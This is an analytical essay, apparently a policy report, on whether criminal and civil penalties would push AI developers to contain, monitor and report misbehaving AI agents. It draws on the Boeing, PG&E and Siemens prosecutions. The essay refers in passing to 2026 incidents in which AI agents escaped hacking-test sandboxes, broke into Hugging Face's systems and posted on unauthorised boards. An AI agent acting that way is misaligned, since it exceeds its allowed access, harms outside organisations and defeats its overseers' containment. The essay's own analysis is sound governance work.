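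A much smaller penalty is enough to make a cheap measure worthwhile for the developer. If running existing monitoring software on every hacking test cost $500,000 a year and cut the risk by the same 6 percentage points, the developer would break even at a penalty of about $83 million. OpenAI already had such software before the Hugging Face incident, so cost was probably not the main reason it left these tests unmonitored.

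A developer's response to the threat depends on its own estimate of the risk, which may be too low. A developer that thinks the $50 million measure would cut the risk from 1% to 0.4% will buy it only if the penalty exceeds $83 billion. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns of a similar problem with lawsuits. The companies most eager to release models may be the ones that judge their own models safest, however irrationally, and the threat of damages affects them least.

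### How large are the penalties?

Some of the relevant penalties are civil. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers that fail to publish required documents or report certain incidents, make misleading statements about safety, or break their own safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, which covers fines for general-purpose models, the maximum depends on the company's turnover.

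The last column of the table uses the probabilities from the example. It gives the most that a developer interested only in avoiding the penalty would spend each year to cut its risk from 10% to 4%.

| Law | Type | Maximum penalty | Most the developer would spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, Article 102 | Criminal | CHF 5 million (about US$6 million), plus recovery of profits | About $36,000 |
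| UK, failure to prevent fraud and corporate manslaughter | Criminal | Unlimited | No fixed limit |
| US, federal felonies in general | Criminal | $500,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more | $240,000, if the loss is $20 million |
| EU AI Act | Administrative | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $2.3 million, for a turnover of $13 billion |
| California, SB 53 | Civil | $1 million per violation | $6,000 |
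| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Civil | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $6,000, or $18,000 for a repeat violation |

The comparison is rough. The California and New York penalties are mainly for breaking rules about documents, reports and frameworks, and a break-in might not involve a violation. But a regulator usually has less to prove than a prosecutor, so its chance of success may be higher than 10%. Even if it always succeeded, a $1 million penalty would justify spending only $60,000.

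OpenAI had a turnover of $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). At that rate, it spent the equivalent of California's maximum penalty about every 15 minutes, and the $50 million measure would have equalled about half a day's spending. The company can afford to pay for the measure, but none of the fixed maximum penalties gives it a financial reason to do so.

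Legislators in California and New York had considered larger penalties. An analysis for the California Assembly records that amendments to SB 53 reduced its maximum penalty from $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the US House of Representatives, would allow penalties of up to $20 million per day. At that rate, a violation would have to last more than a year for the penalties to reach $8.3 billion.

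Two of the laws could in principle produce a penalty that large. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has revenue of more than $350 billion a year, so a fine of 3% would be over $10 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue. British fines have no upper limit, but judges consider how serious the offence was and what the company can pay. The Serious Fraud Office's largest deferred prosecution agreement, reached with Airbus in 2020, cost the company €991 million in Britain.

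### What the formula leaves out

A conviction can cost a company more than the fine. US agencies can bar a convicted company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years, and can suspend it as soon as a grand jury indicts it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost most of its clients after its indictment in 2002 and collapsed. Its collapse seems to be unusual, because the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff examined public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction. Agencies can also make exceptions for suppliers they need, and a government that buys frontier AI models has only a handful to choose from.

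A conviction could lower a developer's share price enough to cost shareholders more than any fine. Stan reports that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion when it went public. If a conviction reduced that valuation by 1%, shareholders would lose $10 billion, which is more than the break-even penalty in the example.

Whether investors would react this way probably depends on who the victims are. The economists Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found in 1993 that companies accused of fraud lose far more in market value than they pay in penalties, apparently because customers and suppliers stop trusting them. But in a later study with Eric Wehrly, they found that polluters lose only about as much as they pay in legal penalties. A polluter's victims usually have no dealings with the company, and neither did OpenAI's. Customers might still worry that agents would misbehave in their own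 systems, but OpenAI's business sales do not seem to have suffered much. The company said in December that its enterprise run rate (yearly sales to businesses at the current pace) had doubled (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

Much of the damage to a company's reputation would also come from the incident itself, with or without a prosecution. The legal scholar Khanna writes in *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation* that studies, including his own, gave little reason to think corporate criminal liability deters much more than civil liability. Jennifer Arlen, co-author of the 1997 article, disagrees with economists who think civil fines are enough. She told the Corporate Crime Reporter, in *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, that prosecutions of companies are still necessary.

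Executives face different incentives from their companies. The company pays for the $50 million measure, but an executive who could go to prison after an incident gets some of the benefit. Personal liability can therefore make executives buy precautions that the company's own finances would not justify. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 2012), a survey of the theory, concludes that the state generally needs to punish both individuals and companies. But for most crimes a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive was personally at fault, so executives may also protect themselves by avoiding information about risks.

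Financial penalties deter the largest disasters least. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so damages give it no financial reason to avoid harm beyond that amount, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. The same is true of fines. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, even if a conviction is certain to follow.

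Prosecutors may hesitate to seek even a fine well below that limit. Dina reports that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, so it would have to pay a large fine with investors' money. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes the company's commitments as a "$441 billion asterisk". A fine that bankrupted such a company would also hurt its suppliers, customers and staff.

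Competition makes precautions more expensive. If the containment measure delayed a release and cost the developer $100 million in sales to a rival, its total cost would be $150 million and the break-even penalty would rise to $25 billion. A law that forced every developer to take the same precaution would reduce the lost sales, because the rival would have to wait too. The threat of punishment after an incident is a less reliable way to reduce them, because a rival that thinks its models are safe may release them without the precaution.

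### When better monitoring leads to more convictions

Even if legislators could set the penalty high enough, a rule that simply penalises a company for every offence may discourage it from monitoring. Arlen (1994) analysed this problem for crimes committed by employees in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Monitoring deters some offences, but it also produces evidence of the others, which prosecutors can use against the company.

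Suppose employees commit 10 offences a year and the authorities detect 10% of them, so the company expects one conviction. With monitoring, employees commit 8 offences, but the authorities detect 30% of them, so the company expects 2.4 convictions. Monitoring prevents two offences a year but more than doubles the company's expected punishment, even before counting the cost of the monitoring.

Raising the fine makes this worse. If each conviction carries a $10 million fine, monitoring raises the company's expected fines from $10 million to $24 million. If the fine is $1 billion, monitoring raises them from $1 billion to $2.4 billion. Monitoring would reduce expected fines only if it cut the number of offences to three or fewer.

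Arlen and Kraakman separate preventive measures from policing measures. A preventive measure makes an offence harder or less rewarding without making detection more likely. A policing measure, such as recording calls, investigating suspicions or reporting offences, increases the chance that the authorities find out. A fine for every offence encourages prevention, because the company avoids a possible fine each time it prevents one, but it may discourage policing, which makes a fine more likely when an offence does occur.

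An AI developer takes a preventive measure when it runs tests on a machine with no network connection, and a policing measure when it keeps complete logs of what its agents did. Software that blocks a dangerous action and alerts a human is both. A developer facing heavy fines for every break-in would have a strong reason to isolate its sandboxes and a weaker reason to keep the logs needed to check whether the isolation worked.

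Arlen and Kraakman's remedy combines high penalties with a large reduction for companies that monitor and report. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen described this as a duty to have an effective compliance programme, report offences and cooperate. A company that fulfils these duties still pays a reduced penalty, because otherwise it would have no reason to consider doing less of the risky activity.

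Suppose, in the same example, that each offence does $9 million of harm. A company that monitors pays $30 million per conviction, which is the harm divided by the 30% chance of detection. Its 8 offences lead to an expected 2.4 convictions and $72 million in fines, which equals the harm they cause. A company that does not monitor expects one conviction and a $100 million fine. Monitoring therefore saves money if it costs less than $28 million.

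In this example, the reduction must exceed 58% before monitoring saves anything. The US Sentencing Guidelines would take only a third off the fine in the previous example if the convicted developer had an effective compliance programme but had not reported the offence. Arlen and Kraakman argued in 1997 that the Guidelines did not give companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

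### Does this apply to AI agents?

Arlen's model is about people who commit crimes on purpose and fear punishment. With an AI agent, by contrast, the developer can block an action as it happens, fix the flaw that made it possible and retrain the model, so monitoring may prevent a much larger share of incidents than it does among employees. If monitoring cut incidents from 10 to 2 while tripling the detection rate from 10% to 30%, the developer would expect 0.6 convictions instead of 1.

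The effect also depends on what outsiders would notice anyway. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, so better logs at OpenAI would not have made detection much more likely. Anthropic's case is closer to the one Arlen describes. It found its incidents by searching its old records, and the first victims it reached had not noticed anything. If each incident had been a crime with a heavy fixed penalty, the search would have been a very bad investment for the company, and its lawyers might well have advised against it.

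The danger is therefore greatest for small, silent incidents. These are also the ones a developer most needs to study, because they can reveal a weakness before an agent does serious damage.

### Tests, logs and memos as evidence

For most serious crimes, a company's guilt depends on what its people knew. This gives a developer a reason to avoid learning facts that could help convict it, even when the law does not punish every incident.

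A dangerous-capability test can show that a model is able to break into computers or escape from a sandbox. If managers see that result and still run the model without stronger containment, a prosecutor could use it to argue that they knew of the danger and were reckless. A developer that never ran the test would be harder to convict, although its model might be just as dangerous.

Agent logs can reveal earlier incidents that staff missed or ignored. OpenAI could trace and notify other affected organisations because it still had the records. A company may generally delete records on a routine schedule if it has no legal duty to keep them and does not expect an investigation. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of documents they publish for five years, but it has no rule on keeping agents' logs. A cautious lawyer could recommend deleting the logs after 30 days, which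 would make a search like OpenAI's or Anthropic's impossible.

In a prosecution, a frank memo is the most dangerous record for the company. If an engineer writes that the sandbox probably leaks and a manager approves the test anyway, the prosecutor has evidence that the manager knew of the risk. The prosecutor may never learn of the same worry if the engineer raises it by phone. The call may lead to the same decision, but it leaves no written record for the next engineer.

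Van der Merwe and colleagues expect the same problem under the civil law of negligence, where fear of liability could stop companies from adequately investigating or documenting the risks of their models. They suggest that legislators could require such investigations, treat them as evidence of care, or make companies liable for some risks without proof of negligence. The last option would remove companies' reason to avoid creating records that would prove negligence, but Arlen's problem would remain if those records also helped outsiders discover the harm.

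Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge at trial, but it does not cover a developer that has simply never investigated. It is also hard to prove why someone did not commission a study.

### Privilege and voluntary disclosure

Lawyers can protect some sensitive work from prosecutors. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that these can include what employees tell the company's lawyers. A related rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither the privilege nor this rule protects the underlying facts, so a prosecutor could still demand the agents' logs and question the staff who read them.

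Companies cannot make a routine safety report secret just by sending a copy to a lawyer. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to give opposing lawyers a security firm's report on it, although the bank's law firm had supervised the work. The judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. An AI developer that must test its models before release would face the same argument about its test results.

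Trying to preserve legal privilege can make an investigation less useful. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in cybersecurity and found that lawyers often restricted what investigators wrote down or shared with the company's security staff. Some investigators made no written recommendations. At an AI developer, the engineers building a new sandbox might never see the full explanation of how agents escaped from the previous one.

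Publication is even riskier, because prosecutors can use a company's own statements against it. If failing to contain AI agents had been an offence, OpenAI's defence lawyers would probably have wanted its post-mortem not to mention the missing monitoring or the decision to let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI might also not have let in the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

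Some evidence counts against this pessimistic view. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published a lot about their incidents even though they already faced possible lawsuits and state investigations. They may have expected the news to come out anyway, or wanted to keep the trust of customers and regulators. But no crime clearly fitted the facts, so their openness is weak evidence of how they would behave if one did.

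### Reporting duties

A duty to report gives developers less choice about whether to disclose incidents. Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York will allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting.

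Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 relies on companies to disclose evidence about risks and lets government bodies check their claims. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a disaster. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

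The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't search its logs may have nothing to report. Developers must separately send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. This helps a little, but the duty doesn't cover every escape.

When a developer discovers an incident, the penalty for not reporting it must be large enough to outweigh the added risk of conviction from reporting. Suppose the fine for a break-in is $40 million, and a developer faces a 30% chance of conviction if it reports the incident and a 10% chance if it stays quiet. Reporting then costs $12 million on average, compared with about $4.1 million for staying quiet, even if the developer also has to pay California's $1 million penalty whenever it is caught. Without any credit for reporting, the penalty for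 silence would have to exceed $80 million before reporting became cheaper. These numbers are again illustrative, but a small penalty for not reporting gives a developer little reason to report when the penalty for the incident itself is large.

California keeps incident reports out of its public-records system, which protects developers from competitors and journalists. But the state's attorney general and emergency services office may share the reports with the federal government and other state agencies, and SB 53 does not bar prosecutors from using them. American pilots get more protection when they report their own mistakes. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

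SB 53 may also make developers' commitments vaguer, because a company can be penalised for breaking its own framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised. A competitor might conclude that it should promise less. However, developers do not always seek weaker obligations. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked for a stronger version in August. If every developer had the same duty, competitors would at least not gain by saying less.

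European regulators rely less on what the company already knows. The Commission can fine a developer for negligent as well as intentional violations, and for withholding documents or giving misleading answers. It can also demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. If a developer avoided testing its own model, the Commission might still test it.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell the authorities about problems that the company would rather not report, which weakens Arlen's perverse effect. If whistleblowers raised the detection rate without monitoring from 10% to 30%, the company in the earlier example would expect 3 convictions without monitoring and 2.4 with it. Monitoring would no longer increase its punishment, because the authorities could find out anyway.

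SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who saw agents on an unauthorised message board would probably not be covered. Davis Polk notes that New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

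Covered employees have fairly strong protection. Large developers must let them raise concerns anonymously, update them every month and normally pass their disclosures to directors each quarter. Directors would then find it harder to claim they had not been told. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

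California also has an older law that protects employees in any industry who report suspected violations of state or federal law. It offers little protection to someone who reports an unsafe test that breaks no law. Making dangerous testing an offence would therefore extend legal protection to many more AI employees, even if prosecutors hardly ever charged anyone with it.

### Which offences reward looking for problems?

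The definition of the offence largely determines whether a developer gains or loses by investigating its own systems.

| Rule | Developer that finds a problem | Developer that does not look |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness | Has created evidence against itself if it carries on | Usually safe, unless it was wilfully blind |
| Prosecution must prove negligence | Can show care if it acts on the finding | Failing to look may itself be negligent |
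| Company must prove reasonable precautions | Has evidence for its defence if it acts | Will struggle to prove its defence |
| Company pays for every incident, whatever its precautions | May face more convictions unless incidents fall sharply | May escape detection |
| Company pays for every incident, but less if it monitors and reports | Pays the lower penalty if it reports | Pays the full penalty if caught |
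| Company must test, monitor and keep logs | Has complied with the duty to look | Guilty even if no incident occurs |

A negligence standard only partly solves the problem, because jurors may judge a company more harshly for mishandling a warning it read than for missing one that a better company would have discovered.

A rule based on reasonable care also works well only if the developer can predict what a court will consider reasonable. Arlen and Kraakman note that companies will monitor too little if courts set the standard too low and too much if they set it too high. Companies may also choose badly when the standard is uncertain. For example, a developer might record everything that looks good in court and neglect an untested idea that could reveal more about its agents.

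A direct duty to monitor hacking tests and keep the logs for several years would be clearer, and a developer could not improve its legal position by remaining ignorant. Legislators would still have to decide how prosecutors may use the results. Many American states faced the same question in the 1990s about companies that inspected their own factories for pollution. By the end of 1996, at least 18 had given these inspections some protection from use as evidence, according to Arlen and Kraakman, who considered these laws flawed too.

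A narrower protection would suit AI developers better. Legislators could bar prosecutors from using a promptly reported test result to prove that the developer knew about a danger before the test, but let them use it to prove that the developer ignored the danger afterwards. An engineer could then write "the sandbox probably leaks" without creating a case against the company, if someone fixed the sandbox before the next test.

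## What prosecutions after fatal safety failures changed

Most American prosecutions of large companies end in a negotiated deal, and its terms can matter more for safety than the fine. The calculations so far left those terms out. Boeing and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) were both prosecuted after failures that killed people, and both failed dangerously again while prosecutors or a judge were supervising them. The German engineering group Siemens seems to have changed much more after its prosecution in 2008, although its crime was bribery and nobody had died.

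### Who enforces the deal

The mildest deal is a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to charge the company if it pays and reforms. Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market legal group, considers it the best result a company can get unless prosecutors drop the matter. A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is harsher because prosecutors do file a charge. Neither deal leads to a conviction if the company keeps its promises. A guilty plea results in a conviction and can bring up to five years of probation.

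If a company breaks a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement, only the prosecutors can act. They usually have a strong case because the company has signed a detailed confession. American judges, unlike British ones, have almost no power to refuse or rewrite these agreements. If the company pleads guilty instead, the judge can reject the plea deal, set conditions of probation and punish the company for breaking them.

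Any of these deals can include a monitor, an outside lawyer or expert who checks the reforms at the company's expense. Monitors usually report to prosecutors, and the public rarely sees the full reports. Monitors can recommend changes, but the deal determines whether the company has to make them.

### Boeing: a charge of deceiving the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots did not know enough about it to recover.

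Boeing had designed MCAS to work only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre, and described it that way to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When it later extended MCAS to nearly the whole range of flying speeds, it told the FAA staff who decide whether an aircraft is airworthy, but not the separate group that decides how much training pilots need. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing explains that the company had a financial reason to keep that group's requirements low. The group had provisionally approved training that pilots could complete on a tablet in a few hours. A stricter decision would have required training in flight simulators, making the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

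In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft discovered the change while using a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Both men then knew that the training group had the wrong information, and they did not correct it.

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge followed the American attribution rule closely, because Boeing admitted that the two technical pilots had committed the crime within the scope of their jobs and partly for the company's benefit. But the charge did not cover the design of MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could push the nose down repeatedly. There is no general federal offence of designing a dangerous aircraft. Prosecutors charged only one person, the chief technical pilot. His lawyers presented him as a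 scapegoat for Boeing's wider failings, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### Three deals in four years

Prosecutors and Boeing negotiated three deals, one of which never took effect.

| | DPA, 2021 | Guilty plea, 2024 (rejected) | Non-prosecution agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | Up to $243.6 million more | $243.6 million more |
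| Payments to victims' families | $500 million | For the judge to decide | $444.5 million more |
| Payments to airlines | $1.77 billion | None | None |
| Minimum spending on compliance, quality and safety | None | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside check | None | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |

The penalty was only about a tenth of the $2.5 billion in Boeing's first deal. Prosecutors based it on what the company had saved by avoiding simulator training, not on the deaths, and it came to less than one day of Boeing's 2018 sales. According to PubKGroup, prosecutors did not require a monitor because they thought the misconduct was limited to a few individuals.

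On January 5, 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon. Everyone survived. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), a summary of the official accident investigation, reports that four bolts were missing. Workers had opened the panel at the factory without creating the required record, so nobody knew to inspect it after they closed it.

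In May 2024 prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. They acknowledged that it had appointed its first global compliance chief in 2020 and introduced training and procedures for dealing honestly with regulators. But it had not sufficiently extended this anti-fraud programme to its factories. Boeing had found in its own risk assessments that doing assembly steps out of order could produce unsafe aircraft, yet executives prioritised keeping aircraft moving through the factories. The compliance department took no part in these assessments. Staff also made hundreds of internal reports about improper "stamping", the procedure by which workers certify that they have finished a step. Boeing responded with more training but did not adequately test whether it worked, and workers at its South Carolina plant stamped steps that nobody had completed.

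Boeing had therefore improved its communication with the regulator more than the work it was reporting on, partly because the agreement required a programme to prevent fraud. Prosecutors could extend that programme to the factories only because Boeing certifies to the FAA that each aircraft is safe, which makes a false factory record a possible source of fraud. AI developers do not have to certify anything similar before each hacking test, so prosecutors would find it harder to extend a similar agreement to those tests.

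Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the deal that December. In his *Order* (2024), he objected to a clause on diversity in choosing the monitor, which he thought would lead prosecutors to consider race. He also objected to his lack of control, because the monitor would have reported to prosecutors and the deal barred the judge from making the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations a condition of probation. Since three years of supervision by prosecutors had failed, he thought the court should step in.

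The rejection ended up reducing supervision of Boeing. After a change of administration, prosecutors signed the non-prosecution agreement in May 2025 and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) states that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed for the safety of the flying public. A year earlier, prosecutors had insisted that only an independent monitor could fix Boeing's culture, but now they let Boeing choose its own consultant. O'Connor called their fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing had signed a confession. But he granted the dismissal, because a judge may not overrule prosecutors who act in good faith.

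Some of the victims' families appealed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had made any challenge to the 2021 agreement moot, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the reasons for the dismissal. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now found it too late. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* page, the court refused a rehearing in May 2026 and closed the case in June.

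### What changed in Boeing's factories

Boeing's production seems to have become safer since 2024, but the FAA probably deserves more credit than the prosecutors. After the panel blew off, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. After inspecting Boeing's production lines, it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). AirInsight describes six measures of quality that Boeing and the FAA checked every month before the FAA allowed an increase. In May 2026 the FAA supported a further increase to 47, according to AviationPros.

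A production limit affects a manufacturer more than a modest fine does. If a 737 MAX sells for roughly $50 million after discounts, four more aircraft a month bring in about $200 million. Each month of delay in raising the limit therefore costs Boeing nearly as much revenue as the entire 2021 penalty, though the lost profit is much smaller. The FAA sought only $3.1 million in fines for safety violations around the time of the blowout, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The limit did not hold Boeing back at first, because investigations and a strike kept production well below 38 a month during 2024.

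In 2019 the FAA had also taken away Boeing's authority to issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025 it let Boeing issue the certificates in alternate weeks, while the FAA issued them in the others. In July 2026 the FAA announced that quality findings had been comparable for eight months, whoever issued the certificates, and returned the task to Boeing completely (FAA, 2026).

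These results come from the FAA, which accident investigators had criticised for ineffective oversight, so it has a reason to report success. They also concern production quality, not whether engineers would tell the FAA about a dangerous design change. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reports that the investigators also saw improvements in training and processes, but thought Boeing and the FAA still had to get better at identifying risks.

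The prosecution may have helped, since the $455 million would increase Boeing's annual spending on these programmes by about 75%, according to a U.S. Department of Justice filing (2024). But the 2025 agreement counts spending from July 2024, so Boeing had probably spent some of the money before it signed. Prosecutors also noted in the agreement that Boeing had made some of its improvements under the FAA's tighter oversight. During the three years when the DPA was the main new source of pressure on Boeing's compliance programme, the company's factories did not improve enough to prevent the blowout.

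### PG&E: a conviction for unsafe practice

One of PG&E's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, in 2010, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*). Prosecutors could charge the company over its safety practice itself because federal law makes it a crime to break pipeline safety rules knowingly and wilfully. In 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of five such violations, which concerned its records and its assessment of dangerous pipelines, and of obstructing the accident investigation.

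PG&E was fined $3 million (The Verge, *PG&E’s criminal probation is ending*, 2022), the maximum of $500,000 for each of its six felonies. Prosecutors had sought up to $562 million under a rule that allows fines of twice the gain or loss, but they dropped that claim during the trial. California's utility regulator had already imposed a $1.6 billion penalty, which did not require a conviction.

The sentence also included a monitor and five years of probation, which began in January 2017. The main danger soon turned out to be in another part of the company. PG&E had neglected the trees around its power lines for decades, and in dry, windy weather a falling tree could start a wildfire. In November 2018 a worn part on an old transmission line failed and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. It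 was fined about $3.5 million, because state law allowed only a very small fine for each death.

Judge William Alsup, who supervised the probation, extended its conditions to cover wildfires. He ordered PG&E to comply with the laws on clearing trees, let the monitor inspect this work, and barred the company from paying dividends until it complied, though it had already suspended them. He later required it to hire at least 30 tree inspectors of its own, and regretted not requiring more.

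After the fires of 2017, he made his most disruptive proposal, which was to require PG&E to switch off lines threatened by uncleared trees before a windstorm. The company resisted, partly because its customers depended on electricity, and he urged the measure without ordering it. PG&E then adopted it voluntarily. In 2019, despite severe storms, none of its local distribution lines started a fire, and its own photographs later showed hundreds of trees and branches lying on lines that had been switched off. Customers complained about the power cuts, so PG&E loosened its criteria. In 2020, a tree fell on a live line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

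Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E’s Probation* (2022) that he had to "acknowledge failure". By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires and killed 113 people while on probation, which he called a "crime spree". The monitor also raised alarms about wildfire prevention in a final report, according to KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'*. ABC10 reported that Alsup invited prosecutors to ask for longer probation, but they declined. He doubted that the law allowed more than five years, and estimated that PG&E needed at least seven more to catch up on tree maintenance.

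Two of his explanations could apply to an AI developer. The first is that PG&E preferred to keep operating until it was certain something was wrong. On the morning of the Dixie Fire in 2021, PG&E learned that two of the three customers on a ten-mile line had lost power. One possible cause was a tree lying on a live wire. The remaining customer, a railway, had a backup battery, so switching off the line would have inconvenienced nobody. PG&E left the power on for more than nine hours, while a fallen tree slowly heated and caught fire. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar choice when they let a test continue after the alert in June 2026.

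The second is outsourcing. PG&E used contractors to find dangerous trees, and Alsup thought it did so partly to have someone to blame in court. When he wanted records, PG&E had to beg the contractors for them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or Meta hired their contractor, Irregular, for that reason, but a judge supervising a developer could require it to check its contractors' work and keep its own copy of the records.

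PG&E had some safety successes after its original conviction, which concerned gas. Its gas network has not had another disaster on the scale of San Bruno, although state regulators found that staff falsified records about locating pipes until 2017. During the Dixie Fire, the company announced settings that cut power faster when something touches a line. It later credited them with reducing fires from the affected lines by about two-thirds in 2022. Alsup thought the settings would have prevented the Dixie Fire and asked why it took a catastrophe for PG&E to adopt them. PG&E avoided further convictions over the Kincade, Zogg and Dixie fires, mainly through civil settlements with local prosecutors worth about $105 million.

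### Siemens: the strongest case for prosecution

For years, Siemens managers used bribes to win contracts around the world. The US Securities and Exchange Commission counted at least 4,283 payments worth about $1.4 billion between 2001 and 2007. In December 2008 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to keeping false accounts and lacking internal controls. It paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities and spent more than $1 billion on its own investigation and reforms.

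Siemens replaced its chief executive and the chairman of its supervisory board in 2007, before the plea. It increased its full-time compliance staff from fewer than 100 to around 500, centralised control of its bank accounts and payments, and offered an amnesty to lower-ranking employees who told investigators what they knew. More than 100 employees came forward. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, then monitored the company for four years.

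American prosecutors rewarded this by settling for $450 million, when the range for the fine under the Sentencing Guidelines was $1.35 billion to $2.7 billion. The discount was in line with the approach Arlen and Kraakman recommend.

The evidence that the change lasted is good but not conclusive. American authorities do not appear to have brought another foreign bribery case against the group, and Siemens reported its own part in a Brazilian cartel. But nobody can count undetected bribes, and much of the praise came from the company, its monitor and the prosecutors who made the deal. When the news organisation 100Reporters sued for the monitor's reports, the Justice Department, Siemens and Waigel all opposed full release. In 2024 Siemens Energy's American arm, which was part of the group at the time of the offence, pleaded guilty to using competitors' confidential information to win a contract,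 and paid $104 million.

| | Boeing | PG&E | Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Deceiving the FAA | Breaking pipeline safety rules and obstruction; later manslaughter | False accounts and weak internal controls |
| Penalty | $487.2 million, plus compensation | $3 million, then about $3.5 million | About $1.6 billion |
| Outside supervision | Prosecutors, then a consultant of its own choice | Judge and monitor for five years | Monitor for four years |
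| Later conduct | False factory records and the 2024 blowout; better production since, according to the FAA | At least 31 wildfires and 113 deaths during probation | No similar bribery case, but a fraud conviction of a former subsidiary |

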